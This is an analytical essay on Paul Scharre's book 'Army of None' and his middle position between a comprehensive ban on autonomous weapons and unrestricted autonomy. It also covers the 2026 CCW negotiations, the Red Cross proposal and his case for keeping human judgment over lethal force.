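# Paul Scharre's middle position on autonomous weapons in Army of None

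## Scharre, his book and the three positions on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself once a person has launched it or switched it on. Diplomats have argued about such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member states decide by consensus. Campaigners want a treaty that bans these weapons. Some military lawyers answer that the existing laws of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), already forbid the harmful uses, so a ban would add nothing useful. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, disagrees with both groups. He doubts that a comprehensive ban (a treaty against developing, producing and using any fully autonomous weapon) would work, but he also thinks it dangerous to set no limits on how armed forces automate the decision to kill. He explains his position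 in *Army of None* (2018), for which he interviewed engineers, officers, lawyers and campaigners.

Before he worked on weapons policy, Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, a special operations unit, and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to his biography on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington (*Paul Scharre*). From 2008 to 2013 he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense (Stanford News, *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*). There he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which does not ban autonomous weapons. From 2014 he ran the Ethical Autonomy Project at CNAS. He became the centre's director of studies in 2021 (CNAS, 2021) and was its executive vice president by September 2026 (CNAS, *Iran, Ukraine,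 and the Future of War*, 2026).

In chapter 16 Scharre quotes an old Washington saying, "where you stand depends on where you sit", to explain why experienced people disagree sharply about these weapons. The saying also applies to Scharre, who led the drafting of a policy that stops short of a ban and takes a similar position in his book.

### Three kinds of weapon

In chapter 3, Scharre argues that a weapon's autonomy depends on how much freedom it has, not on how intelligent it is, so even a fairly stupid machine can be highly autonomous. He counts the whole system as the weapon, meaning the sensor that searches for targets, the element that decides whether to attack, and the munition that does the damage. He then asks which of these jobs a person still does, and whether anyone can intervene once the machine has started.

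With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and the weapon homes in on it, so the human is "in the loop". Scharre's example is the HARM, an American missile that aircraft fire at enemy radars. The pilot already knows that a particular radar is transmitting, and the missile's sensor steers it onto the signal. The HARM flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour and has a range of about 90 kilometres, which gives it some four and a half minutes in the air. That is too little time to search for a target, so a pilot who fired it without a known radar to hit would waste it. The pilot can't call the missile back, so human control lies entirely in the choice of target before launch.

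The Israeli Harpy also attacks radars, but it can stay up for two and a half hours and cover as much as 500 kilometres. It is a loitering munition, a one-way drone that circles over an area looking for a target. The person who launches it decides to destroy any enemy radars in that area, without needing to know where they are or whether there are any. The Harpy then finds and attacks an individual radar without anyone approving the choice. Scharre therefore classes it as a fully autonomous weapon, one that searches for, selects and attacks targets with no person able to intervene. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he likened the HARM to a police dog sent after a running suspect, and contrasted it with a stray that roams the streets and picks its own victims. Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey have all bought the Harpy.

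A supervised autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets itself, but a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships against missiles and aircraft, can work this way. The crew can either approve each shot or let Aegis fire by itself at whatever meets the criteria they have set. Navies want the second mode because an enemy can send too many fast missiles at once for people to respond to each one. Scharre counted at least thirty countries with similar defences. These mostly shoot at objects rather than people, and the crew sits close enough to disable the machine physically if it stops responding to commands.

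Fully autonomous weapons have been rare, although the technology has existed since at least the 1980s. In that decade the US Navy deployed an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern beyond the horizon and attack Soviet ships it found. The Navy never fired it in combat and retired it in the early 1990s. People who knew the programme told Scharre that captains had trouble seeing when they would use it. A ship carries few such missiles, each is expensive, and none can be recovered, so captains had little reason to fire one without knowing where the enemy was. Scharre pointed out at the Carnegie Council that a drone able to return to its ship removes that objection.

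The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. Land mines go off without a human decision and can remain active for decades, but they cannot move or search for targets, and Scharre treats them as a borderline case. He is also not entirely consistent about full autonomy. In chapter 3 he describes the Harpy as a fully autonomous weapon already on sale, but in chapter 16 he writes that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". These statements are compatible only if he meant something more capable in chapter 16, perhaps a machine that could pick out targets among people and buildings.

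Such a machine may now be in use. Rosenquist (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*, cites a New York Times report about a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area and that its onboard AI had picked the target. The definition of an autonomous weapon is still disputed, however. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2026), in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, urge lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

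### The case for a ban

Bonnie Docherty and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, whom Scharre interviewed for chapter 16, are concerned with what states will do once they own autonomous weapons, more than with what the machines can do. They are willing to leave open whether such a weapon could one day comply with IHL. Both have seen what states did with earlier weapons. Docherty, who also lectures at Harvard Law School, has interviewed victims of cluster munitions and other arms in Afghanistan, Iraq, Lebanon and elsewhere. Goose worked on the successful campaigns against land mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

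Land mines are their best evidence. A protocol to the CCW already required armies to keep mines away from populated areas and mark minefields clearly. Scharre agrees that strict obedience would probably have prevented much of the harm. But armies did not obey, and by one estimate more than 110 million mines lay in sixty-eight countries by the mid-1990s. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 then banned antipersonnel mines for its members altogether. Goose expects the same to happen with autonomous weapons. He grants that there may be isolated circumstances in which a state could use one lawfully, but he fears that a state that has the weapons will also use them in other circumstances.

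Docherty adds that when an autonomous weapon goes wrong and kills civilians, there may be nobody accountable to the victims. If the commander meant to kill them, that is a war crime. If not, she thinks it neither fair nor legally workable to hold the commander responsible, and punishing the robot makes no sense. The law generally shields military contractors from civil suits, so the manufacturer escapes liability as well. Without accountability, nothing deters other commanders from carelessness.

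Scharre takes the worry about an accountability gap seriously but thinks a ban would not cure it. The gap opens only when the weapon does something its user did not intend, and people also cause disasters for which no individual is held accountable. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. No individual faced criminal charges, and the US government eventually paid $61.8 million to the victims' families. Scharre concedes more on deterrence, since people who do not expect to be held responsible for what a machine does may well use it where they should not.

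### The case for relying on existing law

Charles Dunlap, a law professor at Duke University, spent thirty-four years as a lawyer in the US Air Force and retired as a major general. He starts from the fact that IHL governs the effects of an attack, whatever the weapon. It forbids attacks on civilians and attacks whose harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. An autonomous weapon that cannot meet those rules in a given place is already illegal to use there. A ban would therefore newly prohibit only lawful uses, and Dunlap thinks some of those could save lives.

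He objects mainly to laws based on a technological "snapshot in time", which ban a weapon as it exists and leave no room for a better version. He complains that the land-mine and cluster-munition treaties also ban mines that switch themselves off and cluster bombs that leave few duds, although these would address the problem that prompted the treaties, explosives that go on killing after the war. In his example, a country that wants to close an enemy airfield for a while could use self-neutralising mines. Because these are banned, a law-abiding state uses the more destructive method of bombing the runway, and aid flights cannot land when the fighting stops.

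Dunlap also expects that governments that care about IHL would give the weapons up under a ban, while leaders like Saddam Hussein or Bashar al-Assad would not.

Scharre finds the snapshot argument particularly relevant to autonomous weapons because the technology is moving so fast. In the wider debate, he compares these weapons to a Rorschach test, since people who trust IHL to cope with new technology see no need for a treaty, while those who don't are drawn to a ban. That seems right as far as it goes, but the history of mines offers some evidence on whether that trust is justified. States had rules on the use of mines and broke them on a vast scale, and Dunlap's call for strict compliance with IHL gives no reason to expect better next time.

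### Arkin's case for better-behaved machines

Ron Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, resists a ban on different grounds. He thinks that people behave badly in war and that machines might do better, because they don't get frightened or angry and have no dead friends to avenge. In a 2008 report for the US Army Research Office, Arkin sketched an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from carrying out an illegal or unethical attack, and concluded that it was possible in theory. He argues that if robots can be more ethical than soldiers, there is a moral duty to use them to save civilians.

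In chapter 17 Scharre gives this view some support. When the US military surveyed its deployed troops in 2006 and 2007, over a third of junior enlisted soldiers said that torture should be allowed to obtain important information about insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Scharre notes that these are attitudes and don't prove that crimes took place. Around 5 per cent said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant without need.

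He also recalls how precision guidance made bombing more accurate. A typical bomb of the Second World War had an even chance of landing within a circle a mile and a quarter across, and bombers needed some 9,000 of them for a 90 per cent chance of destroying an average target. Some guided weapons now land within five feet of the aim point. Arkin regards autonomous weapons as the next step in that progress. But the comparison supports only part of his argument, because guidance made bombs better at hitting what a person had chosen, and Arkin needs a machine that can judge whether to attack at all.

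Scharre warns against portraying Arkin as an enthusiast for robot war. Arkin calls the idea of making everything autonomous "ludicrous" and does not want fully robotic armies. He supports a moratorium on development until people better understand the potential gains and losses, and he would rather slow, inspect and regulate the technology than ban it. The only ban he could imagine supporting would cover machines that learn in the field, without supervision, to attack new types of target. His own invention, the governor, also worries him a little. It has to be inside the weapon, at the point of killing, so anyone who builds it has built most of an autonomous weapon. When Scharre asked whether armed forces would leave such technology unused, Arkin wasn't sure.

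### The "third, middle position"

The label comes from a passage near the end of chapter 16. Scharre writes that, after eight years of work on the subject, he has noticed that people drift quickly towards one of three views. Some want a ban because the weapons might violate IHL. Others say that IHL already prohibits the illegal uses and should be left to work. He places "a third, middle position" between these two, held by people who think some form of regulation may be the answer. He is describing other people's opinions and does not claim the third as his own. He names no one who holds it before moving on to Dunlap, Docherty and Goose.

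Both outer camps have evidence that also counts against the middle position. The mine protocol that armies ignored was a form of regulation, and a rule that names a particular technology can go out of date as fast as a ban.

Other writers use similar terms in different senses. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), which cites Scharre, uses "middle ground" for an assumed scenario rather than a policy of regulation. In that scenario, no ban exists, but the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) comes closer to Scharre's sense in criticizing a "ban or bust" mentality.

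The evidence that the position is Scharre's own comes from later in the book and from what he has said since. In chapter 21 he considers four possible agreements. He judges the first, a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, unlikely to succeed. He is more favorable, though still tentative, about the other three: a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons (those that target people rather than objects such as radars or ships), voluntary rules to keep robots from starting fights in a crisis, and a general principle on the role of human judgment. He is firmer in the conclusion, where he warns against a "pell-mell race forward in autonomy" and writes that states must come together to work out which uses go too far.

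Scharre was still sometimes guarded about his own view. In 2018 he told a Carnegie Council audience that one could make a case for putting machines that target people off limits, but added, "I'm not saying I'm taking this position". By 2024 he had mostly dropped this reserve. In a Foreign Affairs article, which CNAS summarised as *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), he acknowledged that a wholesale ban might not be realistic and urged governments to adopt practical regulations instead.

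Scharre stated his position most plainly in December 2025, when the podcast 80,000 Hours asked him about a global ban. He said he understood the sentiment, but "it's just not realistic". He also called the current lack of any international rules dangerous and asked for guardrails that armed forces might accept.

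## Why he rejects both a comprehensive ban and unrestricted autonomy

Scharre's doubts about a ban come from the history of earlier ones. In chapter 20 he reviews past attempts to outlaw or limit weapons such as expanding bullets, poison gas, land mines and blinding lasers, and asks why some succeeded and others failed. In chapter 21 he says a ban needs three conditions to succeed. States need a clear line they can all recognise. The weapon must seem so horrible, or so useless, that armed forces aren't tempted to break the rule. And each state must be able to trust that its rivals aren't secretly building what it has given up.

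### Why simple rules hold

The first condition comes from the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who illustrated it with the restraint on poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" was a simple rule, while "some gas" would have left each side guessing how much the other would accept, where, and against whom. Scharre thinks this simplicity helped keep European states from gassing one another in a war that otherwise devastated the continent.

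He contrasts gas with bombing. Britain and Germany at first tried to spare each other's cities too, but their bombers attacked ships and then military targets on land, where civilians also died. No single step looked like crossing a line. On 24 August 1940, German crews got lost in the dark and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in retaliation, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

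Scharre argues that armies hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. Japan, for example, used chemical weapons against China, which had none. In his view, a treaty only defines what is off limits, and its legal status seems to have "little to no bearing" on whether it works. That may go too far. States have broken binding treaties, but those violations don't show how often they would have broken non-binding ones.

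Scharre also finds that complete bans have worked better than rules about how to use a weapon. He thinks campaigners for a ban are wise to reject a "partition", a rule that would allow autonomous weapons in some settings but not others, for example under the sea but not in cities. But he objects that nobody can state simply what a complete ban on autonomous weapons would cover.

### A ban on all fully autonomous weapons

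Scharre tries to draft a workable ban. It would have to exempt defences that many navies and armies already own, such as Aegis. Exempting all "defensive" weapons would not work, because states have never agreed on which weapons are defensive. He suggests distinguishing mobile robots from fixed systems, which people can supervise on the spot. Systems mounted on crewed vehicles would count as fixed.

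Missiles are harder to classify. The Harpy differs from the HARM mainly because it can loiter and search, and with some newer missiles an outsider would need to know how the user meant to employ them. Scharre therefore proposes another line, between robots that return to base and munitions that don't. His draft would ban the robots and permit the munitions, on the grounds that nobody can send a one-way weapon on routine patrol. But that leaves the Harpy legal, although he classes it as fully autonomous. Even his most sensible draft falls some way short of the ban that campaigners want.

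Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told Scharre that it was "not a wise campaign strategy" to begin with a definition, because any definition starts an argument about exceptions. Negotiators left the definitions of land mines and cluster munitions until the end and used them to exempt certain weapons, such as an Australian artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. Scharre replies that leaving the definition until the end worked because everyone already knew roughly what a land mine was. With autonomous weapons, some people picture a simple drone that searches a wide area, while others picture a machine with human-level intelligence.

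The ban also falls short on his second condition. When he wrote, six countries, including the United States, Russia and China, were developing experimental stealth drones, which would fly where an enemy could jam their radio links. A drone without a link has to choose its own targets or attack nothing. Few people would be horrified if such a drone destroyed a radar.

His third condition is the hardest to meet because autonomy lies mostly in software. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily see whether a drone will wait for permission to fire. Even after an attack, an outsider may not be able to tell whether a person or the machine chose the target. An armed robot with a human in the loop might need only "a flip of the switch", or a software patch, to become fully autonomous, and Scharre expects states at war to make that change quickly. He acknowledges that some bans have succeeded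 without inspections, but in those cases states had another way of knowing what their rivals were doing, or little reason to cheat.

### Who was asking for the ban

Scharre also distrusts the motives of most states that support a ban. He lists twenty-two supporters, among them Pakistan, Cuba, Zimbabwe, Brazil and the Holy See, and observes that none is a major military power. He doubts that Cuba or Zimbabwe cares more about human rights than Canada, Norway or Switzerland, which had not endorsed a ban. He concludes that most of the twenty-two wanted to constrain stronger states, though he exempts the Holy See and allows that there may be a few other exceptions.

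He thinks these governments may even have misread their own interests. Keeping a person in control of a distant drone requires protected communications, which are expensive and difficult, whereas a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself is comparatively easy to build. Full autonomy could therefore help weak states most once the technology spreads.

Goose accepts that some countries would stay outside a treaty, but he expects it to influence them anyway by stigmatizing the weapons. Scharre agrees that stigma can be powerful, though he notes that dictators have continued to use chemical weapons despite it. He says a ban that bound only law-abiding states would be the worst of all outcomes.

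The argument about motives is weaker than the rest, because a state can support a good rule for selfish reasons, and opponents have selfish reasons too. But it is relevant to whether a ban would pass, since great powers led most earlier attempts to restrict weapons. Scharre blames the campaign's framing for some of their reluctance. Diplomats heard a great deal about civilian casualties but very little about accidental war, which he considers the better reason for a great power to accept limits.

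### A ban on weapons that target people

Scharre is more hopeful about banning only antipersonnel autonomous weapons. Such a ban would have a clearer boundary, because armed forces have no established weapons of this kind for negotiators to exempt. He paraphrases a slogan from John Canning, a US Navy engineer: "let machines target machines; let people target people."

Autonomous weapons that target people are also more frightening than those that target objects, and for good reason. A crew can climb out of its tank if a machine starts targeting tanks, but "a person can't stop being human". Someone who wants to massacre civilians would also have more use for a machine that targets people than for one that targets radars.

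Most of his case, though, depends on military value. Armies automate the decision to fire either because people are too slow or because they can't reach the weapon by radio. Scharre thinks neither reason matters much when the targets are people. Aegis has to react to salvos of fast missiles, whereas massed infantry attacks have not worked since the machine gun was invented. Having a human approve a sentry gun's shot adds perhaps half a second. He expects jamming mainly early in a war, when armed forces are attacking radars, ships and aircraft.

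Compliance would still be hard to verify. A state could keep a mode for hunting people in reserve, and terrorists could build crude versions at home. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a treaty could still prevent mass production, and Scharre agrees that factories that large would be hard to hide. He adds that if the weapons have little military value, a few small violations need not lead everyone else to abandon the ban.

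The war in Ukraine has weakened Scharre's premise that armies would gain little from autonomous weapons that target people. Jamming there has lasted for years, and small drones routinely chase individual soldiers, so a drone that can still kill a person after losing its radio link has an obvious military use. But if an operator picks out a soldier and the drone only finishes the approach alone, the weapon is semi-autonomous, and the ban he discusses would not cover it. Refuting him would require showing that armies gain a lot by letting the machine choose the person.

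There is little public evidence for that. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claim that drones able to strike independently have appeared a few times in conflict zones, but not yet on a wide scale. The drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may be one of them. Their use may be limited because they add little military value, as Scharre predicted, or only because the technology is immature. His forecast now looks doubtful, though nobody has disproved it.

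### The danger of setting no limits

Scharre also opposes letting armed forces automate as they please. His first worry is accidents, and one of his main examples is the American Patriot, a ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The system had misidentified a British Tornado as a missile homing on its radar and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

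A crew sat at the controls both times, so the episode also shows that human supervision doesn't reliably prevent the first mistake. But Scharre argues that a crew can stop after one error, while a fully autonomous weapon may repeat it until it runs out of ammunition, and every copy running the same software may share the fault. In a 2016 report for CNAS on operational risk, he proposed judging such a weapon by how much damage it could do before a person regained control, which means that a weapon that rarely fails can still be too dangerous to use.

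Several machines together may behave in ways that none of their designers expected. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another, and then recovered most of the loss. Exchanges can limit such episodes with circuit breakers, which halt trading. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which opposing weapons set each other off and nobody has the authority to call a halt. The lack of such an authority makes war more dangerous than trading, though the comparison suits cyberattacks or dense missile defences better than it suits ships and drones, which usually need minutes or hours to reach each other.

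In chapter 18 Scharre applies this to crises, when governments are threatening each other but have not yet chosen war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers agreed beforehand that the United States would attack if the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. When a U-2 was shot down, they reconsidered, thinking it might have been an accident. A machine with the original order would have attacked. David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist, told Scharre that people are poor at predicting what they will want in a wholly new situation. Even a weapon that obeyed perfectly could therefore carry out a decision that leaders no longer supported.

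Ending a war could be difficult for a similar reason. The Battle of New Orleans took place after Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Commanders who wanted to stop fully autonomous weapons might likewise be unable to reach them.

Scharre acknowledges some arguments for autonomous weapons. If weapons can fight without a radio link, an enemy gains less by striking satellites first, which could make a surprise attack less tempting. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, also asked whether robots might help a government make its threats believable. If robotic ships had enforced the blockade of Cuba, with orders to fire on anyone who crossed the line, the choice between war and peace would have passed to Moscow. But Horowitz saw a problem with this idea, because Kennedy could not have proved what the ships' software would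 do, and a bluffing president would have made the same claim.

The secrecy of software is therefore a problem for both a comprehensive ban and unrestricted autonomy. States cannot check that a rival has kept a ban, nor can they credibly warn a rival that a machine is unstoppable.

### Rules of the road

For crises, Scharre suggests a code of conduct rather than a treaty. The code might require robotic vehicles to fire only when fired upon, and to keep any return fire limited and proportionate. He compares these rules to the law of the sea, which governs how ships behave when they meet. The code would not be legally binding, but he expects states to follow it out of self-interest, because no government wants a robot to start a war by mistake.

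He accepts that the code would probably collapse once a real war began, but by then it would have served its purpose. False alarms are a harder problem, because a robot that mistakenly detects incoming fire would be following the code when it shot back, and the robot it hit could then do the same. Only the rule that return fire must be "proportionate" would keep the exchange from escalating, and that rule is hard for machines to apply.

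### What states decided in November 2026

Scharre predicted that a comprehensive ban was "almost certain not to pass" in the CCW, where any one state can block a decision. The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement even on a mandate to negotiate binding rules of any kind.

Instead the conference told its expert group to draw up, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and to report in 2028. The group will meet for ten days a year and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the final document. This is a small step forward from the group's previous mandate, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025).

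Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

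Support for binding rules is nevertheless much broader than it was in 2018. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). By October 2026, a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, was asking for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to begin negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reported.

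Scharre's description of the supporters as weak states trying to restrain strong ones no longer fits, since France has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry. But these governments were asking for negotiations on binding rules, which is not the same as endorsing a comprehensive ban, and the two strongest military powers among the opponents still got the outcome they wanted.

Definitions were a smaller obstacle than Scharre expected. The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. The group had been working from the description in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The final version excludes weapons for which a person decides the specific target and the timing of the attack, according to 日本時事新聞. That is close to Scharre's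 own boundary between semi-autonomous weapons and the rest. Scholars such as Horowitz and Lauren Kahn still find the definition troublesome, but states in Geneva agreed on a working description, though not on what to do about such weapons.

The United States had argued for a non-binding text, partly because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Scharre reads history as showing that a rule's clarity matters more than its legal status, which dominated the conference. By that standard, losing the "prohibitions and restrictions" was worse than losing the word "negotiate".

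### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants something between a total ban and existing law. Gisel, an ICRC official, stressed to reporters that the ICRC was not asking states to prohibit all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). It would ban those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) proposes limits on the types of target, how long and over how wide an area the weapons may operate, and their use where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

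ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains the proposed wording for the antipersonnel ban. The ban would cover weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase also used in the treaty on antipersonnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. These reasons are more legal than Scharre's, but they lead to nearly the same position.

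The ICRC would go further and restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can change use, as when a bus carries troops in the morning and civilians by the afternoon. If the drone's software in the Zaporizhzhia attack was aiming at the petrol station itself, a ban on targeting people would not have covered the attack, but this restriction would have.

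Scharre's history suggests that the proposal's antipersonnel ban is more likely to succeed than its limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians. The ban is simple and complete, like "no gas", while the limits are rules about use, the kind he says have "almost always failed in war". States have not yet adopted either. The expert group's agreed text contains no antipersonnel ban, and an earlier draft's restriction to military objects was gone by August.

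### Whether he has changed his mind

Scharre's view of a comprehensive ban has hardly changed. In a 2022 CNAS paper on AI and arms control, he and Megan Lamberth again weighed a weapon's horror against its military value and asked whether states could make restraint work in practice. They thought a ban on all military uses of AI was infeasible but that agreements on particular uses were possible. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he reached the same conclusion as in chapter 21 of *Army of None*.

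Since his 2018 Carnegie Council talk, Scharre has become more willing to argue for limits in his own name. He has called for guardrails, but that does not commit him to a ban on machines that target people.

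## His case for keeping human judgment over lethal force

The last of the four agreements that Scharre considers in chapter 21 would set a general principle about what people must decide in war, however capable machines become, without naming any weapon. He begins his case for it in the book's introduction, with the story of a Soviet officer who did not believe his computer.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The system assigned the warning its highest confidence level. Petrov thought it odd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and the ground radars detected nothing. He thought the chance of a real attack was about 50 percent, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.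 The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Petrov drew on context that was not in the satellite data, such as what a real surprise attack would look like and how new the system was. A machine programmed to require confirmation by radar would also have got it right, but somebody would have had to foresee the problem to write that rule. Petrov could deal with the problem without anyone having foreseen it.

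The other story is Scharre's own. In the spring of 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six walked a slow loop around them with two goats. She was reporting their position to the Taliban by radio, and fighters arrived soon after she left. IHL sets no minimum age for combatants, so Scharre concludes that shooting her would have been lawful. A robot programmed to attack lawful combatants would have killed her. Nobody on the team considered shooting her, and the idea didn't come up even when they discussed afterwards what they should have done differently.

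Better sensors might have helped a machine in Petrov's bunker, but they would not have saved the girl. The more accurately a robot identified her as a spotter, the more certainly it would have fired. She needed someone who could see that killing her was legal but wrong. Both stories are about people who judged well, and Scharre's own survey evidence on soldiers' attitudes shows that many might not.

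### What the law requires of a person

Scharre also makes a legal argument. He quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which says that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons" and not on weapons. A machine may pick out targets, but a person still has to decide whether the attack is lawful.

How much human judgment this requires depends on what counts as one attack. If every shot were a separate attack, a person would have to approve every target. But the Geneva Conventions define an attack as "acts of violence against the adversary", and Scharre takes the plural to mean that one attack can include many engagements. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, told him that the negotiators were thinking of the Second World War, when an attack on a city could involve many units. Anderson added that an attack is still not a whole campaign or war. A 1987 commentary by the Red Cross likewise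 describes an attack as a specific operation "limited in time and place".

In chapter 21, Scharre derives three minimum requirements from this. A person must judge that the attack is lawful. To do so, the person needs specific information about the targets, the weapon, the surroundings and the context. Because these facts can change, the judgment stays valid only if the weapon's autonomy is limited in space, time, possible targets and means of attack.

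A pilot firing a HARM can meet these requirements fairly easily. The pilot knows which radar is transmitting and can find out beforehand what is near it, and little will change during the missile's four and a half minutes of flight.

Someone launching a Harpy knows less. The drone's autonomy is limited, since it attacks only radars, searches a chosen area and stays up for two and a half hours at most. Whether the person knows enough to judge the attack lawful depends on the place. Over a desert where only the enemy's air defences are transmitting, a commander could reasonably do so without knowing where each radar is, but probably could not over a city, where the enemy may have parked a mobile radar beside a hospital. The principle would therefore permit some uses of a weapon that Scharre classes as fully autonomous, so human judgment, in his sense, doesn't always require a human in the loop.

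A long-lived land mine does not keep lethal force under human judgment. The mine never moves, and the soldier who lays it may know the ground well, but it stays lethal after the war has ended, when the soldier's judgment no longer applies. A mine that switched itself off would solve that problem, but it still couldn't distinguish a farmer from a soldier.

### What people do in an attack

In chapter 19, Scharre separates three jobs that people now do when they use a weapon: operating it, acting as a fail-safe if something goes wrong, and acting as moral agents who decide whether force is appropriate. He thinks machines can take over much of the operating but expects them to remain unable to do the other two jobs for the foreseeable future.

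Scharre gives an example from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where their command centre said there was a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using its infrared sensor. Twelve seconds before impact, the sensor's image cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he diverted the weapon into an empty field. A modern bomb could have flown to the coordinates by itself, but an officer with an image of the target and a radio link to the bomb could still have called it off.

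Scharre argues that the communications link between a weapon and its human operator need not be fast. A trained operator can tell a tank from a bus in a grainy 12-kilobyte image. At 50 kilobits a second, about the speed of a 1990s modem, one such image arrives every two seconds. An enemy would have to jam communications almost completely to cut the operator off. This argument does not cover cases where missiles arrive too fast for a person to respond or where there is no link at all.

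### The moral burden of killing

Scharre thinks something would be lost even if a machine had good enough judgment, and he explains why with a thought experiment from a workshop he attended in New York. The participants imagined an algorithm that could weigh everything relevant to whether a patient in a vegetative state should stay on life support, including the chance of recovery, the cost of care and the effect on the family. Its advice might be valuable to the family. Then they imagined connecting the algorithm to the life-support machine so that it could turn the machine off by itself. Everyone recoiled, although this might spare the family a painful decision and lead to the same result.

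Scharre suspects people want to know that somebody has weighed the value of the patient's life. If the patient were someone he loved, he thinks he ought to bear the responsibility himself. He applies the same reasoning to war, and says the strongest ethical objection to autonomous weapons is that "someone should suffer the moral pain of those decisions". This objection concerns the people who kill and their society, while the dignity argument, about which he is much more sceptical, concerns the person killed.

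Scharre knows this burden from experience. On another patrol in Afghanistan, he watched a man through his rifle scope, unsure whether the man was a goatherd or a Taliban scout talking on a radio. The man turned out to be singing, perhaps to his goats, and never knew that Scharre was there. Scharre is sure he made the right decision, but he thinks back to that moment more often than any other from his four combat tours. He concedes that guilt over killing can ruin soldiers' lives, and that handing the decision to machines would presumably spare some of them. This is a real drawback of his position, because soldiers would continue to bear that guilt on behalf of everyone else.

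The burden also matters because people who feel it sometimes hold back. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected cases of soldiers who declined to shoot an enemy who was bathing or smoking a cigarette, whereas an autonomous weapon would have fired. When Scharre raised this at West Point, an army colonel objected that mercy can also get people killed. In Baghdad, some of the colonel's men had surprised a smaller group of insurgents, who threw down their weapons and ran. The Americans let them go, and the colonel was furious because the insurgents had not surrendered and could fight again. Scharre takes the objection seriously and adds that such moments are rare, so mercy alone gives only limited support to the case for human judgment.

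Scharre puts more weight on what happens when nobody feels responsible. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2004 that automation can create a "moral buffer" between people and their actions. She criticised a missile-strike planning tool that communicated with its user through a cheerful cartoon dog. She prefers weapons that require a person to take a positive action before each shot.

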